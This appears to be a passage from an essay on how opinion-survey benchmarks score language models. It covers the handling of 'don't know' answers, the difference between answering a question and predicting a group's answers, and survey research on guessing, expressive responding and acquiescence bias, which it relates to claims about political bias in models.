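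If "don't know" is counted as a fourth option, 379 of 1,199 Egyptians answered correctly, so $c = 0.316$, and a model that is always correct scores 0.31 on GlobalOpinionQA's formula. In Germany, 944 of 1,523 answered correctly, so $c = 0.620$, and the model scores 0.53. Dropping the "don't know" answers raises $c$ to 0.865 in Egypt (379 of 438) and 0.786 in Germany (944 of 1,201). The model then scores 0.73 for Egypt and 0.66 for Germany, which reverses the order of the two countries.

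| Model's answer | Egypt, "don't know" kept | Germany, "don't know" kept | Egypt, "don't know" dropped | Germany, "don't know" dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always India (correct) | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Always "Don't know" | 0.54 | 0.23 | not applicable | not applicable |
| One third on each country | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

The two calculations use the same model and the same people, and differ only in the list of options. An analyst who keeps "don't know" in the list would conclude that the model represents Germans much better than Egyptians, while one who removes it would conclude the opposite.

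The model scores only 0.31 for Egypt because 63% of the Egyptians said they didn't know, an answer the model never gives. A model that always answered "Don't know" would score 0.54 there, higher than one that answers correctly. Mistakes don't explain the low score, since only 4.9% of the Egyptians named a wrong country, against 16.9% of the Germans. Among those who named any country, the error rates were 13.5% and 21.4%.

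Dropping "don't know" brings the comparison closer to one of error rates, but the Egyptian distribution then describes only 438 of 1,199 people. Those 438 are probably better informed about the UN than the rest. A high score would show that the model resembles Egyptians who were willing to name a country, not Egyptians in general.

Only some GlobalOpinionQA questions offer "don't know" as an option. Durmus and colleagues print one, about whether the economic problems of Greece and Italy threaten the respondent's country, that offers only "Major threat", "Minor threat" and "No threat". Averaging over both kinds of question penalises a model that never answers "don't know", but only on the questions that offer that option. Often this makes little difference. In Anthropic's released file, the question about Germany's influence in the European Union has four shares for each country, and the last,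 apparently for people who gave no opinion, is at most 4% in the eight countries listed. Whether "don't know" is included matters most for factual questions about obscure subjects, where many people admit that they don't know.

OpinionQA's formula would add another difficulty, because it was designed for ordered scales such as "A great deal" to "Not at all", and its step counts are meaningless for a list of countries or cities. With the answers in the order of the questionnaire's codes (France, China, India) and "don't know" dropped, an always-correct model scores 0.91 for Egypt and 0.87 for Germany. Swapping France and China lowers the German score to 0.81, while putting India in the middle instead raises it to 0.89.

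### Answering and predicting

Accuracy and the score no longer conflict if the model is asked how Egyptians would answer "Which country has no permanent seat?" instead of being asked that question directly. The answer to the direct question, which is about the United Nations, is India. The correct answer to the question about Egyptians is the survey result: 32% India, 4% China, 1% France and 63% "don't know". A model that puts 100% on India answers the direct question correctly but predicts the Egyptian responses badly.

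A model can therefore predict a population's mistakes accurately without repeating them. It can answer "India" when asked the question itself and forecast 63% "don't know" when asked how the group would respond, without contradicting itself. When a model predicts a group's answers, the distance between its distribution and the group's measures the model's error on both belief and value items, but when it gives a default answer to a belief item, that distance reflects both the model's errors and the group's.

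Prompts often blur the two tasks. Durmus and colleagues' country prompt starts with "How would someone from" and the country's name, which calls for a prediction, but it ends like their default prompt, with the start of a reply for the model to complete, "my answer would be". The country prompt also asks about one person, who would give one answer. The best guess is that an Egyptian would answer "don't know", so a model that puts all its probability on that option has answered the prompt sensibly. Yet it scores only 0.54, because the researchers compare its probabilities with the whole country's answers. That comparison works as a test of prediction only if the model's probability for each letter is meant to be the chance that a randomly chosen Egyptian would give that answer.

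A prompt can remove the ambiguity by asking for the shares directly. One of the German prompts in *Survey Response Generation* (2025) asks the model to act as a political scientist who predicts answers to a question, and to give a probability for each option. A correct reply can't be mistaken for the model's own view.

### Getting a distribution out of a model

Whether a model can predict a group's answers depends heavily on the format in which it has to give its predictions. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compares letter probabilities, stated percentages and a sequence of 30 answers, which the model writes as if 30 members of the group had replied.

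In the first task, the prompt described a biased coin, gave the probability of heads and asked the model to simulate a flip. Although the prompt included the correct answer, the probabilities the model assigned to "H" and "T" were far from it. The model came much closer when it wrote out a sequence of 30 flips or stated the percentages directly.

The same pattern appeared with survey questions. Meister and colleagues used 100 contentious questions from OpinionQA, 100 questions from GlobalOpinionQA on which countries disagreed, and a new set about which books people would like to read. They steered the models towards particular groups and measured the *total variation distance*, which is the share of probability that would have to move to other options for the model's distribution to match the group's, regardless of how many steps it moves. Lower is better, and an even spread over the options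 gets 0.363.

| Model | Stated percentages | Sequence of 30 answers | Letter probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

When answers were read from letter probabilities, all three models did worse than an even spread, which requires no knowledge of the group. GPT-4 was the worst of the three by this method but the best when it stated percentages. Flattening its letter probabilities with a standard correction cut the distance from 0.550 to 0.273, so much of its error came from overconfidence. The same correction barely helped Llama 3. A low steered score in the older benchmarks may therefore reflect how the answer was read more than the model's ignorance about the group.

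Meister and colleagues call the difference between stating a distribution and producing samples from it the *knowledge-to-simulation gap*. The distance from the true distribution was 9% larger for sequences than for stated percentages with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 44% larger with Anthropic's Opus. Part of this gap is unavoidable, since even 30 draws from the true distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average.

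Even the better predictions are far from perfect. On the OpinionQA and book questions, GPT-4 had a distance of 0.204, against 0.250 for crowd workers who guessed other people's answers. Meister and colleagues did not find this very encouraging, because people are known to be poor judges of the other political party's views. The models also relied on stereotypes. When told to answer as Democrats, they gave the answer "very unlikely" to read a given book an average probability of 13%, while the true figure for Democrats was 33%. Showing the models a group's real answers to five similar questions reduced such errors. These examples are evidence about the group, so they can improve a model's predictions without changing its answer to any question of fact.

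Later studies mostly support asking models to state percentages. Hu and colleagues found that stated percentages did better than letter probabilities for every instruction-tuned model they tested (those with extra training to follow users' requests). *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports that most general-purpose models also predict better when they state a distribution than when researchers question them repeatedly and count the answers. It reports the reverse for models built specifically to imitate human behaviour. One of these, Centaur-70B, ranked second when its answers were counted and last when it had to state the distribution.

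Repeated questioning also has a practical weakness. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* tests a version that collects five single answers per question, so every estimated share is a multiple of 20% and the method can't represent the 4% of Egyptians who chose China. More samples don't help if the model gives nearly the same reply each time. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B had to predict where passengers leaving one American airport would fly. Repeated single choices covered very few destinations, whereas one request for a full distribution produced 34 or 35. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) instead has the model answer in the role of many invented people, and the researchers either average the percentages that these personas state or count one choice from each.

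Asking a model to reason first does not reliably improve its score. *Beyond Averages* (2026) found that prompts for explicit reasoning made models' distributions match people's less well, across model families and sizes. Its data cover consumer choices, which have no correct answer, so the models can't have scored lower by working out a fact that respondents had missed. On factual-belief questions that would be an additional risk, especially if the prompt leaves it unclear whether the model should give its own answer or predict people's answers.

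Stated percentages are a good way to test predictions, but they can't simply replace letter probabilities in an audit of default answers. If a prompt names no group and asks for a percentage on each option, "India 97%" could mean that the model is 97% confident or that it expects 97% of people to say India. Asking what share of people would choose each option removes the ambiguity, but it also turns the default answer into a prediction. The score may well rise, but it no longer measures what the model tells a user who asks about the Security Council.

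## Whether wrong survey answers are real beliefs

An opinion-survey benchmark treats a poll's percentages as measures of what a group believes, even when they count wrong answers to factual questions. Pollsters and journalists often do the same. *Partisan Bias in Surveys* cites a polling firm that described its results in 2010 as "the actual percentages of adults who believe these things are true". Political scientists are more doubtful, because many people have no settled view before an interviewer asks for one.

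People can give a wrong answer without believing it in several ways. In *expressive responding*, they give an answer they do not believe to signal loyalty or feeling. For example, a Republican who knows that unemployment fell under a Democratic president might say that it rose, to show disapproval of the president. Other people guess, or agree with whatever statement they hear. Most experiments on the subject come from the United States and compare Democrats with Republicans, whose answers to factual questions often differ widely.

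### Paying for correct answers

If people give false answers because they enjoy cheering for their party, paying for correct answers should make some of them stop. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) tested this in two experiments, reported in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*. In the first, a random half of the Democrats and Republicans in a national survey learned that correct answers would improve their chance of winning a gift card. The gap between the parties' answers was about 55% smaller in this group than among those offered nothing. In the second, which ran online, payments for correct answers reduced the gap by about 60%. Adding a smaller payment for "don't know" brought the reduction to about 80%.

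A simple model shows why the payment for "don't know" matters. Suppose a respondent chooses the option $j$ with the highest value of

$$p_j\,m + b_j$$

where $p_j$ is how likely she thinks it is that option $j$ is correct, $m$ is the payment for a correct answer, and $b_j$ is what the satisfaction of giving that answer is worth to her. In an ordinary survey $m$ is zero, so even a small satisfaction can decide the answer. Now suppose that a correct answer pays $1, that there are four options, and that the answer that flatters her party is worth 20 cents to her. If she is 70% sure of a different answer and gives each of the others 10%, that answer is worth 70 cents and the flattering one 30 cents, so she reports what she believes. If she has no idea and gives every option 25%, the flattering answer is worth 45 cents and each of the others 25 cents. The payment hasn't changed her answer, because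 she has no belief to report. But if "don't know" pays 50 cents, she will choose that.

In this model, paying for correct answers only stops people who know the right answer from giving a wrong one to support their party. Paying for "don't know" as well also reduces partisan guessing among people who don't know the answer. The larger reduction in the partisan gap, 80% rather than 60%, fits that account, and Bullock and colleagues conclude that Americans often recognise their own lack of knowledge.

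In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) ran similar tests on questions about the economy, such as whether conditions had improved. Supporters of the president's party usually give more positive answers than its opponents. In two surveys of nationally representative samples, they offered some respondents money for accuracy and showed others an on-screen appeal to answer accurately. Both treatments significantly reduced the difference between the parties. Respondents could ignore the appeal without losing money, so its success suggests that many had been treating a factual question as a request for their opinion of the government, more than lying for fun.

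The instructions in the 2004 survey would also have increased guessing. They told respondents that many people don't know the answers and added, "We encourage you to take a guess on every question." Survey organisations differ on whether to encourage guessing, and their choice affects the distribution of answers that a benchmark later uses. For example, many Canadians said they didn't know where the IMF has its headquarters. If interviewers had pressed them, most would probably have named a city, often the wrong one.

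However, the 55–80% reductions in payment experiments may overstate how much of the gap was insincere. Payment rewards the answer that respondents expect the researcher to mark as correct, which may not be what they believe. Someone who thinks the government falsifies its unemployment figures can still earn the money by giving the official figure. Payment may also make people think harder and reach an answer they otherwise wouldn't have. In both cases, the gap shrinks even though the original answer was sincere.

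### Wrong answers that people seem to mean

Other experiments narrowed the gap much less. In *Telling The Truth About Believing The Lies* (2018), Berinsky asked Republicans whether Barack Obama is a Muslim, and Democrats whether members of the federal government knew about the September 11 attacks in advance. He ran several experiments to discourage people from endorsing these rumours merely to show their dislike of a politician, but none had a detectable effect. In his 2018 slides on the research, he concludes that the vast majority of people who endorse such rumours believe them.

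A null result can also mean that the treatment was too weak to change anyone's behaviour. Berinsky's conclusion is more persuasive because several different treatments failed, but it covers only two rumours and is more about whether respondents meant their answers than how firmly they believed them. His slides also show that respondents were unsure about nearly as many rumours as they accepted, with averages of 1.7 and 1.8 from a longer list.

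In *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior*, Peterson and Iyengar (2021) let respondents search for information before answering each question and paid some of them for correct answers. Payment only modestly reduced the partisan gap in answers, and it did not reduce partisan differences in where respondents looked for information. The second result is hard to explain as cheerleading. A respondent who still consults her own side's news outlets when she wants the money probably trusts them, since otherwise she would have a good reason to look elsewhere.

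In the PsyPost article *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (2020), Peterson said that partisan gaps might shrink more on topics where being wrong has serious consequences. COVID-19 offered a test because a false belief about the virus could endanger a person's health. In *Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment*, Peterson and Iyengar (2022) found that a financial penalty for knowingly giving wrong answers did not change the level of disagreement about the pandemic. The gap was smaller among people who worried about catching the virus but larger among the elderly, who were in the most danger. Peterson and Iyengar interpret the disagreements as genuine.

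More recent work suggests how such disagreements can arise between people who start with the same information. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* (March 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned participants to teams. Participants more readily accepted information that favoured their own team. Because the assignment was random, the teams could not have differed systematically in what they already knew. This is good evidence that loyalty affects which claims people accept, though people may say they accept a flattering claim to support their team without believing it.

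These results conflict less than they seem to. The studies used different questions, and only some offered money for admitting ignorance. They also mostly measure the gap between the parties, not the number of people who are wrong. If payment moves as many Democrats as Republicans from a wrong answer to the right one, errors become less common but the gap stays the same.

### Guesses and firm beliefs

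People can answer a survey question sincerely and still barely believe their answer. To test how firmly they believe it, researchers can ask how sure they are or repeat the question later. Someone who firmly believes a false claim should give the same answer both times, while someone who guessed may not.

Graham (2022), in *Measuring Misperceptions?*, asked people factual questions on topics such as climate change, vaccine side effects and the COVID-19 death toll, along with how certain they were, and later asked again. Even people who said they were 100% certain of a false answer often changed it. Their answers were about as stable as those of people who claimed to be certain that electrons are larger than atoms or that lasers work by focusing sound waves. Few people have any political or personal attachment to a false idea about lasers, so the respondents who gave that answer probably worked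 it out from scraps of knowledge during the survey. Graham's comparison suggests that many apparent political misperceptions arise in the same way.

*Misinformed*, a Duke University dissertation, estimates that misperceptions in surveys are four times more likely to be uncertain guesses than firmly held beliefs. It also shows why guesses can be wrong in a consistent direction. In estimates of the size of 42 demographic groups from 35,000 respondents in 22 countries, uncertain people overestimated small groups and underestimated large ones. The dissertation's explanation is that they sensibly combined a vague impression of the group with a general expectation about group sizes.

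For example, suppose someone has the vague but correct impression that a minority makes up 5% of the population, but expects a typical group to make up about 40%. If she gives the impression a weight of 0.6 and the expectation 0.4, her estimate is $0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 40 = 19\%$. This is almost four times the true figure, although nobody has misled her. A model trained to match such answers would learn the exaggeration as though it were the public's considered view.

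The American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of US voters, asks people to choose the more likely of two opposite statements and then say how confident they are. *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (Hill and Roberts, 2022) reports the 2020 results. The first column of percentages in the table below is calculated from the paper's unweighted counts. Each range gives the results for the two orders in which the ANES listed the confidence options.

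| Mistaken statement | Chose it | "Extremely" confident, among those who chose it | "Extremely" confident, among those who chose the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most scientific evidence shows that childhood vaccines cause autism | 10% | 10–15% | 33–35% |
| World temperatures have not risen on average over the last 100 years | 12% | 9% | 31–38% |
| Scientific evidence shows that hydroxychloroquine is a safe and effective COVID-19 treatment | 24% | 14–16% | 27–30% |
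| Russia did not try to interfere in the 2016 election | 28% | 15–17% | 24–32% |
| Trump's administration deported more unauthorised immigrants than Obama's | 55% | 11–15% | 12–16% |

On the first four questions, people who were wrong were much less likely to be extremely confident than people who were right. Only 1.0–1.5% of all respondents chose the statement about vaccines and autism and said they were extremely confident. On deportations, most people were wrong, but few respondents, right or wrong, were very sure. "Extremely" is a demanding standard, and a moderately confident person also has a belief. Still, a benchmark that uses only the first column treats hesitant and firm answers the same.

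Graham argues in *Trump's Big Lie* that polls exaggerate belief in misinformation on most issues, but that the claim that Donald Trump won the 2020 election is an exception. The usual tests for guessing and expressive responding suggest that most Republicans who endorse this claim do believe it. Researchers therefore have to estimate separately for each question what share of wrong answers reflects real belief.

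### When people agree with anything

Many surveys ask whether a statement is true or whether the respondent agrees with it. Some people tend to answer "true" or "agree" whatever the statement is, which is called *acquiescence bias* or agreement bias. Hill and Roberts measured it by writing an opposite version of each statement and randomly choosing which version each respondent saw. If people responded only to the content, the share who accepted a claim should equal the share who rejected its opposite.

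Six surveys in the United States and China included 53 comparisons between the share of respondents who accepted a claim and the share who rejected its opposite. In a December 2020 survey of 2,055 Americans, 64% accepted the true statement that the FBI director had told Congress in October 2016 about newly found emails relevant to its investigation of Hillary Clinton. When the statement said that he had *not* told Congress, only 22% rejected it. Similarly, 44% accepted the false statement that the emails had changed the director's conclusion that Clinton should not face charges, but only 11% rejected the opposite version. In all of these figures, "not sure" counts as not endorsing the claim.

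Hill and Roberts propose correcting for agreement bias by averaging the results from the original and opposite wordings. If $Y^*$ is the share who would endorse a claim without the bias and $\delta$ is the size of the bias, the original wording gives $Y^* + \delta$ and the opposite wording gives $Y^* - \delta$, so the average is $Y^*$. For the false statement about the emails, this is $(44 + 11)/2 = 27.5\%$, with a bias of 16.5 points in each direction. The method assumes that the bias is equally strong for both wordings, which the researchers say they have not tested.

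Agreement bias makes people look better informed than they are when a statement is true, and more misinformed when it is false. A benchmark that includes only one wording cannot separate this bias from belief. A model that always rejected the false claim about the emails would seem far from the public if the benchmark used the original wording, which would set the target for that claim at 44%, but close if it used the opposite wording, which would set it at 11%.

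Even when respondents were paid for accuracy, their answers depended on how a statement was worded. Hill and Roberts surveyed 1,992 American adults from a nationally representative panel, asking for the probability that a statement was true and setting the payment rule so that honest probabilities gave the best chance of a bonus. One statement was that the Trump administration's 2018 budget had proposed cutting food stamps by *more* than $60 billion over five years, and the opposite version said *less*. The implied probability of the larger cut differed by 46 points between the versions. Few people know such a figure, and those who didn't may have assumed that the researchers would not show them a false statement.

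The bias also varies with sample quality. In August 2025, Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026, *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*) repeated part of the experiment with 2,193 people from Lucid, the online marketplace that had supplied the 2020 respondents, and 3,036 from Bovitz, a more carefully managed panel. They counted agreement as 1, "Not sure" as 0.5 and disagreement as 0. The average difference between the two wordings was 14.7 percentage points in the original data, 11.7 in the new Lucid sample and 4.9 in the Bovitz sample.

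Cruz and colleagues had started from an error in the original analysis. The survey company had coded the education of 14 respondents as −3105, meaning "None of the above", and the analysis had treated this number as a real level of schooling. In a correction to *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, Hill and Roberts (2025) confirmed that fixing the error left their main results standing but reversed the link with education. People with more education appeared to be *more* prone to agree, which contradicted decades of earlier research.

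In the new surveys, the odd pattern reappeared in the Lucid sample but not in the Bovitz one, where the researchers could check people's stated education against the company's records. Cruz and colleagues conclude that inattentive people and people who misreport their education had produced it. A weaker version remained even among Lucid respondents who passed every attention check. Anyone who compares a model with "postgraduates" in a poor sample may partly be comparing it with people who misreported their education and marked statements "true" without paying attention.

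OpinionQA's data come from a panel that Pew recruits through random addresses, so this kind of fraud is probably a smaller problem there. Agreement bias is not necessarily smaller, because the food stamps question produced a 46-point difference on a carefully recruited panel and a 32-point difference on Lucid. The bias seems to depend on how obscure the topic is as well as on who answers. It was 4.7 points larger on average in Hill and Roberts's Chinese samples than in their American ones, perhaps because some of the questions were about American politics. If countries differ in how readily people agree, GlobalOpinionQA's comparisons between them will partly reflect that difference.

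For some claims, the question's wording makes little difference. Cruz and colleagues asked whether the city manager of Springfield, Ohio, had confirmed credible reports that people were eating pets, a false claim that spread widely in the 2024 campaign. In the Bovitz sample, about 35% of people with no more than a high-school education agreed with the claim, compared with about 25% of postgraduates. Agreement did not differ significantly between the two wordings at any education level. Agreement bias can't explain those answers, although guessing or party loyalty still might.

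### "According to the theory of evolution"

Adding a few words to a survey question can change how many people seem to know a fact. For decades, American surveys of scientific literacy have asked whether it is true that "human beings, as we know them today, developed from earlier species of animals". In a 2012 experiment in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, 48% of respondents correctly answered that it is. In another randomly chosen group, the statement began with "according to the theory of evolution", and 72% answered correctly. Adding "according to astronomers" to the statement that the universe began with a huge explosion raised the share of correct answers from 39% to 60%. The US National Science Board published these results in *Science and Engineering Indicators 2014*.

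Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argues that the plain question about evolution measures a person's identity as well as their knowledge. In *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem* (2015), he compares people's answers with their scores on a broader test of scientific reasoning. Among less religious people, those with higher scores were more likely to answer the plain question correctly, but scores made little difference among more religious people. When the question included the added words, higher scorers in both groups were more likely to answer correctly. Religious people who understood science well evidently knew what the theory of evolution says, but used the plain question to affirm their faith.

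Similarly, Kahan found that liberals and conservatives disagreed sharply about whether human activity is warming the planet, but gave much closer answers to questions about what climate scientists believe.

These results can also be read another way, because the added words change the question. "Did humans develop from earlier species?" is about biology, whereas the longer version is about what a theory says. A creationist can sincerely answer "false" to the first and "true" to the second, holding a false belief about human origins while describing the theory correctly. The 24-point difference shows that many people who reject evolution know what scientists say about it. It doesn't show how many of them were expressing an identity rather than a belief, and for some religious people the two may be impossible to separate.

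Neither the plain wording nor the longer one gives the single correct measure of public knowledge. On a benchmark with the plain wording, a model would score well by calling evolution true about half the time. On one with the longer wording, it would score well by doing so almost three-quarters of the time.

### How much of the score is at stake

On belief items, a benchmark may partly reward a model for matching guesses, political signals or the effects of question format. The experiments do not show how much of the match these account for. In the earlier example of two groups with error rates of 0.40 and 0.16, a model that answered every belief item correctly scored 0.06 higher for the second group. If the difference in errors shrank by 80%, as the partisan gap did when Bullock and colleagues also paid for "don't know" answers, that advantage would fall to 0.012. If the difference did not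 shrink, as in the COVID-19 experiment, the advantage would stay at 0.06.

These figures illustrate the uncertainty and are not estimates for any real benchmark. The payment experiments used questions on which the parties were likely to disagree, while benchmarks also include many less divisive ones. Respondents in the experiments were mostly Americans answering online, while many of those in GlobalOpinionQA spoke to an interviewer in person. Someone who would endorse a conspiracy theory online may be embarrassed to do so in front of an interviewer, in which case the survey would understate how common the mistaken belief is.

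### The same problems on value questions

Agreement bias affects value items too. Hill and Roberts found that 80% of Americans agreed that presidential candidates should accept the outcome of an election they narrowly lose, but only 52% disagreed with the statement that candidates "need not" accept it. Similarly, 24% agreed that regular people sometimes need to be a little violent to make sure votes are counted correctly, twice the share who disagreed with the opposite statement. In *American endorsement of conspiracy theories is smaller than you think*, an interview published by the University of California research institute IGCC, Hill said he suspected the effect was unusually large because the survey took place in December 2020, soon after a disputed election. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* describes the same weakness in the agree-or-disagree statements that researchers use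 to measure populism, racism and sexism.

People can also answer a value question without having a view on it. Someone who has never thought about whether freedom matters more than equality may pick one at random, and the benchmark will record a preference. Expressive responding can also occur, as when a voter who has doubts about a president's conduct calls it entirely acceptable out of loyalty. These answers misreport what the person thinks, but a model that matches them is not repeating a factual error about the world.

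Insincere answers are harder to detect on value items, because researchers can't pay respondents for correct answers when there are none. They can still ask the same question twice or reverse its wording. Adding "according to" would not help, because it replaces the value question with a factual one. For example, adding "according to the Catholic Church" to a value item about whether divorce is morally acceptable turns it into a belief item about the Church's teaching.

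## How accurate default answers can look like bias

Language models' default answers usually resemble some groups' answers more than others'. Part of this difference could come from accuracy, because a model that answers factual-belief questions correctly will resemble the groups that make fewer mistakes. Researchers often interpret the difference as political or cultural bias.

### The results from 2023

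Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models on OpinionQA. Some were base models, trained only to continue text from the internet. Others had further training based on people's ratings of their replies. The table gives the default scores of two OpenAI base models, ada and davinci, and of text-davinci-003, which had this further training.

| Group | ada | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
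| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.810 | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.768 | 0.711 |

Both base models were closest to moderates, while text-davinci-003 was closest to liberals and furthest from the very conservative. The score for ada was higher for people earning under $30,000 (0.833) than for those earning $100,000 or more (0.807), but text-davinci-003 had a higher score for the richer group (0.708 against 0.692). Santurkar and colleagues note that the groups closest to OpenAI's later models resemble the crowd workers OpenAI had described for a related model, many of whom were young and had a college degree.

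That explanation is plausible, but the further training may also have made the model more accurate. If liberals and richer people made fewer mistakes on the belief items, greater accuracy would have moved the model's answers closer to theirs. On religion, text-davinci-003 was closer to conservatives, so neither explanation fits every topic equally well.

The model's overconfidence probably made the gaps larger too. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another choose the first of two options. A model that splits its probability evenly scores 0.90 for both groups, but one that always picks the first option scores 0.60 for the first group and 0.40 for the second. Because text-davinci-003 usually put nearly all its probability on one option, even a slight tendency towards one group's answers could produce a clear gap on both belief and value items.

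On GlobalOpinionQA, Durmus and colleagues found that the default answers of one Anthropic model were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking the questions in Russian did not make the model's answers closest to Russians' answers. The researchers attribute the pattern to training text mostly in English and ratings mainly from North Americans. Accuracy could also have contributed if people in those countries made fewer mistakes, but this can't be assumed. Among people who named a city for the IMF's headquarters, for example, Canadians were wrong more often than Singaporeans.

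Neither study reports scores for belief and value items separately, so neither shows how much of the difference between groups comes from accuracy.

### How much of the gap accuracy could produce

For text-davinci-003, the gap between liberals and the very conservative was 0.060. If a quarter of OpinionQA's questions were two-option belief items, then by the earlier formula for an always-correct model, accuracy could produce the whole gap only if the very conservative were wrong 24 percentage points more often than liberals on those items. If a tenth of the questions were such items, the difference would have to be 60 points.

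A 24-point difference is possible on divisive subjects, but a 60-point average difference is not believable. In the sample of 40 GlobalOpinionQA questions classified earlier, about a tenth could have had a fairly firm answer. If OpinionQA is similar, accuracy on established facts probably explains only part of the gap. The calculation also overstates the effect of accuracy, since text-davinci-003 did not get every fact right. But belief questions without a firm answer may also contribute to the gap, because a model and a well-informed group could both lean towards the better-supported answer.

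### Facts that the public gets wrong

Accuracy can make a model's answers differ from a population's only where many people are wrong. Gapminder (2017), an organisation that tests public knowledge of global trends, asked people in 14 rich countries 12 factual questions with three options each. Respondents answered an average of 2.2 correctly, while random guessing would average 4. On a thirteenth question, about climate experts' forecasts, 87% were right, so Gapminder left it out of the score.

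If the average share of people, 18%, were right on each of the 12 questions, an always-correct model would score about 0.21 on GlobalOpinionQA's formula, compared with about 0.74 on the climate question. A benchmark with many questions like those 12 would therefore make an accurate model look very unlike the public, while questions like the climate one would hardly have that effect.

Chatbots do seem to get such facts right more often than the public does. WAB's *Factfulness, Inquiry & Global Ignorance*, a school's resource page, describes a Gapminder test from early 2025 in which several chatbots far outperformed people but still showed some misconceptions. According to Gapminder's *Artificial Worldview Benchmark Methodology*, the test used 365 factual questions, each worded in 108 ways. The wording sometimes changed the answer. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro greatly overstated North America's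 share of the world's waste when asked for text for a museum poster, but gave the correct share when asked to explain its answer in three steps. One default prompt is therefore not enough to establish what a model gets right.

*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of retirement attitudes, reports a similar result. Its simulated survey respondents answered a compound-interest question unrealistically well.

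Climate change shows how hard it can be to separate accuracy from attitude. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) compares models with people on the question "How do you describe your level of concern about climate change?" In the human survey, 49% were very or extremely concerned and 26% had little or no concern. All nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, chose one of the two highest levels in every one of 100 responses. (The researchers gave the models role prompts, so these are not pure default answers.)

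Part of this difference could be factual, because people who don't think the planet is warming have less reason to worry. But concern is a mixed item. Someone can accept climate science and still be only somewhat concerned, perhaps because other problems seem more urgent. Knowing the science would not by itself lead a model to give the same level of concern 100 times out of 100.

### Training a model on facts

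In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a *reward model* to prefer true statements also gives it a political lean. A reward model gives text a numerical score. Developers use these scores to train chatbots, so a reward model's preferences can influence a chatbot's answers.

The researchers trained three base models of different sizes to score true statements higher than false ones. They trained each model separately on four collections of true and false statements, which covered scientific facts, facts about entities in Wikipedia, questions designed to elicit popular falsehoods, and simple facts that other language models had generated. They then used the trained models to score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. The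 left-leaning statements got the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and collection. This left lean usually grew with model size.

Three publicly available reward models, which other developers had trained on people's preferences, also leaned left.

The fact-trained models' lean varied by topic. Each figure in the table is the sum of the general effect from the researchers' regression and the effect for that topic. The figures are in the models' own reward units, which have no direct equivalent in alignment scores.

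| Topic | Statement with the higher score | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | Left-leaning | 0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | Left-leaning | 0.12 |
| Renewable energy | Left-leaning | 0.11 |
| Climate change | Left-leaning | 0.07 |
| Taxation | Right-leaning | 0.03 |
| Death penalty | Right-leaning | 0.15 |

Fulay and colleagues checked two possible confounds. The first was political content in the training data. Using a keyword search and then manual labelling, they found it in about 2% of the questions about popular falsehoods and less than 1% of the other collections. They removed these examples before training the models, so the lean can't have come from them. The second was style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contained more negations, for example, a model could learn to give negations lower scores and appear to lean left. To test this, they trained a simple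 program that used only short word sequences. It showed a similar lean when trained on the generated facts, so style may explain that result, but its results on the other three collections didn't clearly match the models' results.

GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the political statements, which may have introduced another confound. A small Google model classified the left-leaning statements as "liberal" with an average probability of 0.81, but the right-leaning ones as "conservative" with an average of only 0.65. Perhaps GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote less typical statements for the right. The researchers leave open whether training for a goal other than truth would produce a larger or smaller lean.

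Most of the political statements in this experiment have no correct answer, so it does not measure how much of an opinion-survey gap comes from correct answers. One pair, for example, contrasts equal rights for LGBTQ+ people with the view that marriage should be only between a man and a woman. The models' lean was also larger on labour unions than on climate change, the reverse of what one would expect if they had simply applied scientific knowledge. The experiment raises the possibility that training for truth also changes answers to value questions. Such a change would be a real shift in the model's stated values, even though training on facts caused it.

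### Leans on questions without a correct answer

Several studies suggest that accuracy doesn't explain the whole difference between groups, because the difference persists on value items. *IssueBench* (2025) measures the positions that models take when they help users write about political issues. On 17 of 20 issues, the models were closer to Democratic voters than to Republican ones. All of them strongly supported legalising same-sex marriage, as most Democrats do. They also consistently opposed the death penalty, although Democrats were almost evenly divided on it. Facts alone don't require either position. The researchers could not determine the cause, but suggest that developers' instructions to encourage fairness and kindness may lead models to support same-sex marriage.

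*Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with German political parties using the Wahl-O-Mat, an online tool that matches voters' positions with those of the parties. The models, especially the larger ones, were closer to left-leaning parties. Many of the positions in the tool depend on values as well as facts, so accuracy alone may not explain the pattern, even though larger models usually answer factual questions more accurately.

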